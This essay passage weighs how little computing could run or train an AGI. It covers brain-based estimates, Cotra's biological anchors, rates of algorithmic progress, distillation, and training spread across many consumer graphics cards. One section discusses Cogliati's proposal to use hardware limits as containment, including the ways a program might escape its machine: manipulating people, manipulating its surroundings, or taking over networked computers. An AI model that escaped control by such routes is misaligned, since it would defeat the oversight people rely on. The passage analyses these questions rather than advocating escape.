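The disagreement will probably last until someone builds a machine that learns and invents as people do. Byrnes lowered his percentages a little before publishing because of the objection. In 2024, after working out why spare capacity helps learning, he wrote that he could now see how, even on his own view of the brain, bandwidth might turn out to be "a huge constraint after all". He still thought it probably would not, and expected researchers to find ways around it if it did.

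### What a working brain proves

Carlsmith compares his method to estimating how many bricks are needed to bridge a river by looking at a bridge that already crosses it. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but the builder still doesn't know the minimum because nobody has worked out the limits of bridge-building. The brain is like a bridge made of steel, so the builder also has to estimate how many bricks could replace a given amount of steel. Nearly all the disagreement over the numbers in this section is about that conversion.

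Byrnes describes the brain's computing as an upper limit on what an AGI needs and says everyone agrees on that much. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that an AGI might need more than the brain, because early versions of anything are crude and silicon has its own constraints. Both positions make sense if they concern different programs. If the conversion is right, some possible program does a person's work with no more computing than the brain uses, but the programs people actually write may need much more. Carlsmith treats "findability", the question of what engineering and training could really produce, as a separate constraint that his estimates do not include.

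There are reasons to expect engineers to design something more efficient than the brain. Evolution did not select for the ability to do physics, and brains are made of neurons, which pass signals slowly. Byrnes believes that the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is mainly a way of coping with that slowness. Chess is the usual precedent for outperforming the brain. Christiano remarked in 2018 that a program far smaller than an insect's brain can play chess much better than any person. Byrnes compared a chess network of under 50 million parameters with a honey bee's billion or so synapses and found the remark plausible. Christiano also thought that a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's might conceivably outdo human scientists if someone designed it for science.

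But Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to as efficient as possible at some tasks that use most of its resources. If invention is one of them, an AGI would need nearly as much computing as the brain, and could run on a single card only if the lowest estimates of the brain's computing are right. Chess cannot settle whether invention is such a task, because people had written down the rules of chess long before they programmed a computer to play it, and nobody has done that for research.

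Powerful hardware alone has not been enough so far. When Carlsmith published his report, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was running at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times the amount he thought would probably suffice. It still could not replace a scientist, because nobody knew what program to run.

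## How small could the software become?

Brain-based estimates do not settle how much less computing would be enough. Yudkowsky's guesses about the 286 and the 1995 home computer are far below all of these estimates. He did not reach his guesses by counting synapses, a method he rejected altogether in the conversation with Ngo. He argued that people know in detail how much energy a human body and a modern AI system use, and can see that neither figure predicts the other. He expects the same to be true of computing once anyone understands how an AGI works. The case for a very small program therefore has to rest on arguments other than brain-based estimates.

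### Why anyone expects a small program

One reason AGI might need less computing than the brain is that human brains did not evolve to do science, but Byrnes gives this limited weight. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he puts the reduction from dropping tasks such as smell at "probably a factor of 2 or something". He allows for a larger but uncertain reduction because the brain's layout is presumably not the best one for science. When people propose improvements on the brain's design, he usually thinks that the brain already works that way or that its own way is better. He also thinks a small team could settle the necessary details by trial and error, and rejects the view that evolution packed in so much finely tuned machinery that programmers will need a long time to match it.

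Another reason the software could shrink is that first versions are wasteful. Byrnes gives the example of attention, the operation a language model uses to work out which earlier words matter to the current one. Researchers at first combined it with several other components, but *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) showed that most of these were unnecessary.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that making a fixed algorithm efficient "often pales compared to the gains on switching to different algorithms". His main example in Ngo and Yudkowsky is the start of deep learning. For years, networks of more than a few layers did not work at any size, because the signals that adjust the parameters grew out of control or shrank to almost nothing as they passed through the layers. Around 2006, researchers found a better way to set the parameters' starting values, which let them train perhaps six layers instead of three.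 Yudkowsky doubts that training enormous networks is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, and expects other methods to replace it if the world lasts another ten or twenty years. Ngo was unconvinced, because neural networks seemed to him to have improved fairly steadily over many decades. He would more readily expect further revolutions if neural networks were a recent invention.

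The last argument for small software is that intelligence itself may be compact. Cogliati guesses that 64 KiB of machine code would be more than enough for a program that trains and runs a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, together with a simple simulation of classical physics. He suspects that the code of a dangerous AGI could be about as short. He may well be right about the code, but the computer also has to hold what the program has learned. Transformers already have short code, yet the models fill hundreds of gigabytes, mostly with what they learned in training.

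None of this gives a numerical estimate. The 1995 computer, if it was a 90 MHz Pentium, could do at most about 10⁸ FLOP/s, a millionth of the 10¹⁴ that Byrnes considers a safe upper limit. Even after Byrnes's unexplained reduction by a factor of 100, the program would still have to become ten thousand times more efficient to run on that computer.

Yudkowsky says he distrusts the brain-based figures because he has specific ideas about how to build an AGI, which he declines to describe. He argues that publishing a true theory of AGI would do the world a disservice, and that an argument based on a false one would be unsound. Byrnes's remark that he knew of no written justification was still in his post when he last added to it, in December 2025. Yudkowsky may have good reasons for his silence, but nobody can check an argument he keeps to himself, so his two figures carry no more weight than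 any informed person's guess.

### Pixels and megabytes

Byrnes repeats an objection from an online comment that a 286 is too slow to see in real time, because that requires at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. The arithmetic supports this for ordinary video. At 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames a second, video contains 9.2 million pixels a second. A 286 ran at roughly 6 to 12 million clock cycles a second and needed two cycles for its simplest addition, so it could do at most about 3 to 6 million additions a second, less than one per pixel.

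The objection refutes the claim only if the machine must see as well as a person. If it did nothing else, the processor would have 60 to 120 cycles for each pixel of a 100-by-100-pixel picture refreshed ten times a second. A program could also do without video, since blind people have general intelligence and much scientific work consists of text and numbers. Yudkowsky wrote "human-equivalent", however, and conceded only that the system might have worse motor control. His claim is probably false if it covers everything a human can do, but this objection doesn't refute it if it covers only reasoning.

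Memory is harder to get around. A 286 can address only 16 MB, whatever program it runs. Byrnes has a "hunch" that the world is too complicated for 16 MB of knowledge to support human-equivalent behaviour. His own estimates of what a person has stored, first 10 GB and later 100 GB, are about 600 and 6,000 times larger. An AGI might need less than a person, whose memory includes things it could lack, such as faces and tunes. The pixel argument is only a weak objection to the 1995 computer, but the memory objection applies to it too, because computers then commonly had 8 or 16 MB.

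A program can sometimes compute information when it is needed instead of storing it. For example, hobbyists in the demoscene write programs of a few kilobytes that produce minutes of elaborate animation by calculating each image from formulas. But there is no known short formula for the grammar of English, the habits of insects or the side effects of drugs. Recomputing also takes time, and Byrnes thinks the 286 is too slow to make up for missing knowledge this way. A hard disk would hold more than memory, but it is much slower to read.

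Cogliati replied to Byrnes in the comments that a small computer might instead be able to design biological machinery and use it to build itself a better computer. He reasoned that a 286 or a 1995 home computer could hold the whole genome of *Pelagibacter ubique*, one of the simplest free-living bacteria, along with a simple model of every atom in its largest protein. The genome has 1,308,759 base pairs, which take up about 330 kilobytes at two bits each. He concluded that it would be very hard to prove that a 1995 computer couldn't become the seed of an AGI.

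He is right that it would be hard to prove. But designing a new bacterium is far harder than storing a description of one. The designer must predict how unfamiliar molecules will fold and interact, and must try enormous numbers of them, which takes more computing power than these machines have. The program would also have to store information about what to look for in less than 16 MB.

### Cogliati's search for a safe machine

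*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* begins with a story that helps explain Cogliati's wish for proof. Astronomers find a damaged alien probe containing glass plates with programs and designs for computers to run them on. The designs range from a mechanical calculating engine to a machine about as powerful as Watson. People could run the programs on their own computers, but they would not know what the programs were for, and they would have to decide how powerful a computer to risk using. Experience with human software would not help them decide, because the programs' author may be far more capable than any human programmer. Yudkowsky's sentence about the 286 describes the same situation.

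Cogliati thinks a program could escape its machine by manipulating people or its physical surroundings, or by taking over other computers. Manipulating people probably requires fluent language, and manipulating the surroundings requires some ability to simulate them. He argues that if a computer has too little memory for either, a program on it cannot escape by those means.

He applies this to the Commodore 64. An adult's vocabulary is about 20,000 words. A published list of 10,000 common English words, without definitions, takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the Commodore's 65,536. Programs that handle language usually represent each word by at least a hundred numbers. At one byte per number, even 512 KiB would hold only about 5,000 words. SHRDLU, a famous early language program, needed roughly that much memory for a vocabulary of fewer than 500 words, and it could handle conversations only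 about toy blocks.

This is good evidence that a Commodore 64 cannot hold an open-ended conversation, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Cogliati says the vocabulary would not fit "without compression", but word lists compress well, and a program could swindle people with fewer than 20,000 words. Viruses have taken over computers for decades without using language, so Cogliati has to add the condition that nobody connects the Commodore to a network. He also counts a disk drive that the computer controls as extra memory, but not a cassette recorder whose buttons a person has to press.

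He hopes that a real proof is possible. Mathematicians have shown that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but that result applies only to machines with unlimited memory, and a real computer has a fixed amount. Someone could in principle follow every state the machine can be in, but 64 KiB of memory has 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible states, which is far too many to check. A proof would therefore need a theory of what intelligence requires, and no such theory exists.

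For the Cray-1, Cogliati no longer offers a proof and relies instead on the decades of use that produced no AGI. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard people tried to build AGI and whether they knew what to try. Very few of those programmers were trying to build a general intelligence. The few who worked on neural networks could not train deep ones, and Yudkowsky's account of 2006 suggests that they lacked a method as well as a powerful enough computer. Their failure shows that a Cray-1 is not enough for people who know as little about building AGI as they did.

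Cogliati's treatment of Watson weakens the inference further. He judges Watson probably dangerous, but notes that computers of its class had existed for over a decade without producing an AGI. He explains that researchers have since learned more about AI, and that people can discuss the question only in worlds where no such disaster has happened. Both explanations apply equally to the Cray-1. If a decade without an AGI is weak evidence that Watson is safe, fifty years without one on a weaker machine is only somewhat better evidence, and it is better mainly because so many more people had a machine of that class.

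His other evidence is that evolution has never produced a general intelligence with a brain the size of a fruit fly's, which has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. He considers that roughly comparable to a Cray-1. Evolution has run for far longer than people have been programming, and over far more designs. But it selected for flies that fed and mated, and their brains could be made only of neurons. Insects cannot play chess either, even though chess programs need very little hardware.

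The Raspberry Pi is about 84 times faster than the Cray-1, with 500 times its memory, and it can run some language models. Cogliati cannot tell from his evidence whether it is safe, because the argument from experience needs decades of use and the argument from memory fails at 4 GiB. He proposes experiments that might reduce the uncertainty, such as finding the least hardware on which a program can play chess or Go at expert level. Another experiment uses cellular automata, artificial worlds in which each square of a grid changes according to its neighbours. In one of these worlds, people have built a machine of 94,794 squares that can run any program and copy itself. Cogliati would give a computer the rules of a new world and measure how much computing power it needs to design a similar machine there. This would test general ability better than chess does, since the program could not rely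 on knowledge its programmers had put in.

### Small programs that do one thing well

Christiano's remark about chess and insect brains, which Byrnes quotes, was part of a larger argument. People once thought chess used all of a person's intelligence, but programs turned out to need only a tiny amount of computation to play it well. Christiano said that science makes better use of the brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

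Byrnes's comparison with a honey bee is only about size, and it relies on guesses he found online for the size of a related Go program. Even if one parameter corresponds to one synapse, a smaller network does not necessarily use less computing. Networks of this type apply the same parameters at every square of the board, and the program runs the network again for every position it considers, which may be thousands before each move.

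Older-style chess programs give a cleaner measure of speed. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated how strongly Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play on earlier computers. He found that on a 486 PC from 1994, it would play about as well as IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Better software improved play as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in computing power would have. Programs based on neural networks lost more of their strength on slow machines.

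This is the best evidence for the general idea behind Yudkowsky's guess. With the right software, a home computer of the mid-1990s could have done something that almost everyone then thought required a supercomputer. But a hundredfold saving is much smaller than the roughly millionfold saving that the 1995 claim requires. Chess also has exact rules and a clear test of success, and programmers had decades of experience with it. And Stockfish's developers improved it by playing vast numbers of test games on modern computers, so the program that fits on a 486 is partly a product of hardware that nobody had in 1994.

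Very small networks can also solve puzzles that seem to call for reasoning. Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025) describes a network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its own answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, two sets of puzzles in which the solver has to work out, from a few examples, the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Many language models thousands of times larger did worse at the time. The result shows that repeated computation can replace many parameters, which matters for a machine with little memory. But the network was trained on puzzles of this kind and could do nothing else. It stored no language or facts, and the need to store these is the main reason that general systems are large.

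At the other extreme, a language network with 25,000 parameters runs on a Commodore 64, the machine that Cogliati calls safe. The network is a transformer, from a 2026 project by the programmer gizmo64k, and is included in the *'AI hardware' directory*, a list of links kept by the writer Gwern Branwen. At one byte each, the parameters take up less than half the computer's memory. The type of network behind current AI therefore does not depend on modern chips, but the amount of knowledge a network can hold does depend on space. GPT-3 has seven million times as many parameters, and 25,000 is barely more than one for each word an adult knows.

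These cases may also be unrepresentative, because people notice a small program when it does something that seemed to need a large one, and those are the tasks that turned out to be easy. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Ngo, saying that AI tends to surprise people first at tasks that require less thought than they had supposed. Many had expected Go to need deeper thinking than it did. Driving had looked like a natural task for machine learning, but it proved difficult because of the last 0.1% of road conditions.

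He also finds Christiano's crow implausible. He told Ngo that he could not easily picture a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was superhuman at science because it specialised in science. He thinks that inventing something new means abandoning the assumptions behind one's earlier answers and questions, in areas where nobody can supply a billion practice examples. Since he makes the most radical claim about hardware and also thinks science needs deep general intelligence, he must believe that such intelligence fits in a small machine. Small programs for narrow tasks offer little support for that.

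### From the data centre to the laptop

Some people on LessWrong argue that anyone confident that a large AI training cluster is enough for AGI should mostly expect a laptop to be enough too, unless they have a detailed theory that the computing requirement falls between the two. By their rough figures, a laptop does about 10¹³ FLOP/s and a future one might do 10¹⁵, while a large training cluster does 10²⁰ and a future one might do 10²³. They apply the argument to training an AGI as well as to running one.

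The argument treats the unknown requirement as equally likely to fall in any power of ten. If it could be anywhere from 1 FLOP/s to 10²⁰, the laptop covers 13 of the 20 powers of ten, so the chance that it is enough is 65%. But hardly anyone thinks 1 FLOP/s might be enough. If the range starts at 10⁸, about the speed of the 1995 computer, the laptop covers 5 of 12 powers, or 42%, and the future laptop covers 58%. The conclusion therefore depends on the lower limit, which Cogliati was unable to find.

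The inference also depends on why someone is confident that a data centre would be enough. A person who thinks that intelligence mainly needs the right idea has no reason to place the requirement just above a laptop's power. But most people who are confident in data centres have watched language models improve as companies spent more computing on them. That experience gives them a specific theory of the kind the argument requires, and it puts the computing needed near the top of the range. The inference therefore works best for people who already expect a new method.

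Another reply is that the brain learns efficiently partly because evolution did much of the work beforehand and passed on the results in the genes. In the same way, a laptop might be able to finish an AGI from parts that larger computers had already produced, but not to build one from scratch, just as someone might be able to grow a particular strain of bacteria in a garage only after obtaining a sample of it.

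Tarleton, a participant in the LessWrong discussion, distinguishes two predictions. Byrnes seems to predict that one PC will be enough after people have done experiments elsewhere that use more computing. Adam Scholl, another participant, predicts that one PC could be enough without those experiments. The small program may exist in both cases, but in the first, finding it takes a great deal of computing. The chess evidence fits the first prediction better, since modern computers helped to produce the software that would have beaten Kasparov on a 1994 PC.

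Yudkowsky speaks of centuries of human work, which would put the discovery much further off. On this view, a tiny AGI is possible in the way that a microchip was possible in ancient Rome. The materials existed, but people still needed centuries of learning to make one. The delay might be much shorter if the first AGIs did the research, since they could think faster than people and work in large numbers. They would presumably do that work on the large computers they started on, so the small version would come after the first AGI.

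No known theory sets a limit on how small the software for intelligence could become, as physics does for the efficiency of engines. The first practical steam engines turned about 0.5% of the energy in their fuel into work, so later engines could be at most 200 times as efficient, and thermodynamics sets the real limit lower. A brain-like system, which the computer engineer estimated at 68 terabytes, would have to shrink nearly 3,000 times to fit on an RTX 4090 and about 4 million times to fit in a 286. Removing unneeded connections and storing numbers in fewer bits might make it a hundred times smaller. The rest of the reduction would have to come from a better understanding of how thinking works, and nobody knows whether that could contribute a factor of ten or a factor of a million.

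## The computing needed to train such a system

Even if an AGI program could fit on a gaming PC, someone would first have to train it, and training current models takes a far more powerful computer than running them does.

Training a language model takes far more computing than answering a user, partly because training involves far more words. Developers train their largest models on trillions of words, whereas an answer contains a few hundred. Each word also takes about three times as much computing to learn from as to write. Writing a word takes two operations per parameter, and learning from one takes those two plus about four more, which calculate how each parameter should change.

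Training also takes more memory than running a finished model. With the usual method, the computer keeps two copies of each parameter at different precisions, the change it has just calculated, and two running averages of earlier changes, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter. A finished model can take up half a byte per parameter. An RTX 4090's 24 GB can therefore hold 48 billion parameters for running but only 1.5 billion for training, before allowing for working space. The gap is wider for the strongest models. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that one may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics chips to train but only a few to run.

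### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She asked how much computation had gone into "training" the human brain. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, that question can mean several things, so she worked out six answers, which she called biological anchors.

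The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, a span of about 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra then raised the estimate because machines are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives her median as 10²⁷ FLOP. A summary by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives 10²⁸ and adds that she assigned this anchor a weight of only 5%.

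For three neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed a network that uses as much computing per second as the brain and estimated the computing needed to train it by existing methods. That amount depends on how many examples the network needs and how long each one lasts. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that manages a building project might get it only after months. Cotra called this delay the horizon length. Her estimates run from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP, mainly because she tried short, medium and long horizons. Another anchor, which uses the size of the human genome to set the number of parameters, has a median of 10³³ FLOP.

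The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system since the first neurons. In a passage quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* suggests lowering this upper bound to 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra's figure leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment, which rerunning evolution on a computer would also require.

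The table converts these amounts into RTX 4090s running at peak speed for a year, each of which would perform 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Training | FLOP | RTX 4090s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 115 |
| One human lifetime, without Cotra's allowance | 10²⁴ | 380 |
| Roughly the largest runs of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 |
| Lifetime anchor, median | 10²⁷ | 380,000 |
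| Neural-network anchors | 10³² to 10³⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

Only the lifetime anchor suggests that an AGI could possibly be trained on consumer hardware. Without better methods, even its median estimate is far more computing than that hardware can provide.

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of spending and progress, and her central date for transformative AI fell in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), considers its premises impressively correct but its conclusion about twenty years too late. According to his diagnosis, which a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing, but the efficiency of methods grew by 200% a year. She had assumed about 32% a year, or a doubling every two and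 a half years. The computing needed for training therefore falls so quickly that any fixed estimate soon goes out of date.

### Why a person is so cheap to train

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out a puzzling gap between humans and AI in estimates of how much computation training takes compared with a year of work. A human brain does about 20 times as much computation growing from a newborn's into a competent 20-year-old engineer's as it then does in a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put the ratio for AI at "several hundred million". Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated that figure from language models.

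For a language model, the ratio depends on the amount of training text. Training takes six operations per parameter per word and running takes two, so the number of parameters cancels out and the ratio is three times the number of words in the training data, divided by the number the model produces in a year. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion words or fragments of words. At three a second, roughly the speed of speech, it would produce 95 million in a year, for a ratio of about 9,500. A model trained on 30 trillion words would have a ratio near a million. Karnofsky's figure would require about 300 times more data than that, so it applies to a future system much larger than today's. But even GPT-3's ratio is hundreds of times higher than a person's.

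Byrnes says he has no great answer beyond "different algorithms are different". If the brain learns by a better method, a program using that method would need far less training than a language model.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, has proposed that human brains are too large for the amount they learn. In 2022, researchers found that developers should increase a model's training data in step with its parameters, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they tested. By that rule, a network with as many connections as a brain should learn for millions of years, but people die long before then. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory capacity is too small to support it, that evidence about how people's skills level off fits it poorly, and that the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the same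 rule to apply.

These explanations have different consequences for a gaming PC. If Shulman is right, a program can learn from little experience by being very large, but then it will not fit on one card. If evolution did most of the learning in advance, as some of Byrnes's critics argue, a programmer would have to find or copy the results before a lifetime's training would be enough. Training would take little enough computing for one machine only if the brain's learning method is better and also compact.

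Byrnes concludes that if the ratio is 20 and a gaming PC can run an AGI, people could also train one from scratch on untraceable hardware. But a card just fast enough to run an AGI at human speed would need 20 years to give it 20 years of experience. To finish in one year, the owner would need 20 such cards or a program that runs at 20 times human speed. Byrnes's unexplained 100-fold reduction would cut the time on one card to about ten weeks.

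Training would take longer under Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Thirty years at that rate is about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 some 380 years at full speed. A thousand cards would need under five months if they divided the work perfectly.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so large training runs commonly reach only 30 to 50% of peak speed. At 40%, the single card would need about 950 years and the thousand cards nearly a year. Calculating at lower precision would be faster, which may roughly cancel out this slowdown.

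Memory is harder to work around. Cannell estimates that training an AGI would take about a thousand graphics chips, and he attributes this to memory rather than arithmetic. A thousand cards have 24 terabytes in total, enough to train 1.5 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each. A network with one parameter for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would need 1,600 terabytes, or 67,000 cards. As with running a model, a PC owner could keep some parameters in main memory or on disk, but training would be slower.

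### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a model needs to match an older one. If last year's methods took 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some test score and this year's take a third of that, efficiency has tripled. The term "algorithmic progress" is misleading, because the gains also come from better training data.

The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They fitted an equation that links a model's error to its size, training data and release date. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, a little under a threefold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval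 for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Other figures are close to this one. Byrnes lists three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), with halving times between six and eight months. But Ho has become less confident. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that his equation treated every company's methods as equally good at any date, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimated growth rate much too high or too low, possibly nine times too high. Ho's best guess is now about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He raised his estimate partly because the older studies left out improvements in post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant or a better reasoner.

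The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index that averages ten tests. For each score, he picked every model that had reached it with less training compute than any before, and drew a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives a gain of about 60 times a year, and the median gives 16. Individual lines range from 2 to 30,000. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Researchers at Epoch AI had obtained a median of about 10 with nearly the same method, but considered it unreliable and put it in an appendix.

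Much of the difference arises because the estimates measure different kinds of progress. Scher measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that someone else has already reached. These developers may use the older model to generate training data, and they know the goal is possible. The other kind of progress is the rise in the best performance anyone can reach as methods improve. Catch-up is the relevant measure for someone who wants to repeat a laboratory's work at home.

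Even as a measure of catch-up, 60 is probably too high. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, or to have seen the questions. Many are also reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer. For example, in Scher's own comparison of two Chinese models, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it wrote many more words before answering. Shah nevertheless agreed that three times a year is too low for catch-up.

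Training would have to become about 190,000 times more efficient before one RTX 4090, running at full speed for a year, could reproduce a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model. That would take about 11 years if efficiency tripled every year, about three if it grew 60-fold every year, and a little over five at Ho's best guess of 10-fold. Better hardware would shorten the wait. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, which would cut the 11 years to eight for someone who kept buying new cards at the same price.

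The model would also have to become small enough to train in the card's memory, which may be easier than it sounds. EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 1.2 billion parameters, scored at least 25 on Scher's index, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4. But Shah said he had "no idea what's going on with that model", so its score may reflect the tests more than its general ability.

The calculation also concerns abilities that a large model already has, and nobody can yet plot such a trend for AGI. Hernandez and Brown, who found the 44-fold gain in image recognition that Ngo cited to Yudkowsky, argue in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that efficiency at a task may often improve faster before anyone can do the task than afterwards. The improvement that first makes an ability feasible can be enormous, but a series that begins with the first success omits it.

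### Gains that appear only at large scale

Extrapolating to one card assumes that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known improvements from a modern transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements and the change from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

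That is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues explain much of the gap by showing that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of training. In their experiments it rose from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and obtained a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced earlier advice to put more of the computing into larger models and less into data, contributed a factor of 3.7 at that scale. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

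On this account, much of the apparent progress came from using a few good ideas in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this growth can be mistaken for invention. If a new method's advantage over an old one increases as training runs grow, someone who keeps comparing the latest models with the old method will record an improvement every year, even if nobody has invented anything since. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one sequence of modern models would improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

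A single gaming card is powerful enough to benefit from the transformer. It can perform 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, about a fifth of the 2023 figure, so most of the 3,360-fold gain would be available to its owner. But the owner already has that gain, and to reduce the requirement another 190,000 times, researchers must find methods that work better at the card's own scale. Gundlach and colleagues found only modest gains of that kind.

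*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version as an equation, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is a model's ability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute. Better methods raise ability only until A equals T. Beyond that point, further improvements in methods don't help without more training compute. The same appendix offers another reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because their employers kept buying larger ones. With only small computers, they might have found methods that suit those instead.

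The evidence for scale-dependence is also limited. Ho and colleagues earlier looked for it in their data and found a negligible effect. Ho now takes it seriously, but notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the claims about large models require extrapolating across about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might have narrowed the gap they measured, and that they ran no experiments on training data.

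Patel and Han ran some of the missing experiments in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained small models with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Data and methods together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year. At that rate, the factor of 190,000 would take 27 years. That is probably too long, because the experiments left out synthetic data and post-training, which have contributed heavily to recent progress. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models most, because they have no capacity to spare for useless text.

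Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 finished models released between late 2022 and early 2025, regardless of what went into them. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the top to the amount of training compute. But among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low score on a broad exam (15% after correction for guessing) fell fiftyfold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The lower figure is almost exactly what an RTX 4090 could perform in a year at peak speed.

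So modest abilities have quickly come within reach of a single graphics card, while the best models have continued to need more computing. These results are compatible with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who isolated the effect of the methods. The models trained with little computing could also draw on better data and post-training, and some probably learned from the output of larger models.

### Starting from someone else's model

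Training a small model on the output of a large one is called distillation. The small model learns to imitate the large one's answers, which contain much of what matters in a more usable form than raw text alone. Ho's standard example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's measured ability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% as much compute as training BERT. But BERT had to be trained first, so the total compute needed to produce DistilBERT from scratch was 103% of BERT's.

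Distillation makes estimates of catch-up hard to interpret. Scher counts it as progress, because in practice later developers will have earlier models to learn from. That is reasonable for estimating how soon a known ability will reach small computers. It is much less useful for judging whether someone could create an AGI on a small computer when no larger AGI exists to copy. Distillation also requires access to the earlier model. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic had cut OpenAI's staff off from its Claude models, and a company that kept its best model private would prevent others from distilling it.

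Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of an existing model with a small amount of further training. At six operations per parameter per word, training a 30-billion-parameter model on another 10 million words takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about six hours on an RTX 4090 at full speed. Adjusting every parameter would take 480 GB of memory at 16 bytes each, far more than the card has. Engineers therefore store the original parameters in compressed form, leave them unchanged, and train a much smaller set of additional ones. At half a byte each, the 30 billion original parameters take up 15 GB, which leaves some room for the additional ones.

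Byrnes thinks the puzzle about training ratios may matter little in practice because, even if only a few companies could train an AGI from scratch, he expects the parameters of a trained one to reach the dark web sooner or later. He thinks fine-tuning it would carry similar risks to training a new one and cost far less. But his argument depends on a leak or a public release, and on someone having paid to train the original.

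### Many machines, far apart

Gaming cards could also share the training. Byrnes puts the number of RTX 4090s sold by early 2023 at some 130,000, which would have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If all their owners cooperated, the cards could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 18 months, even without any progress in methods.

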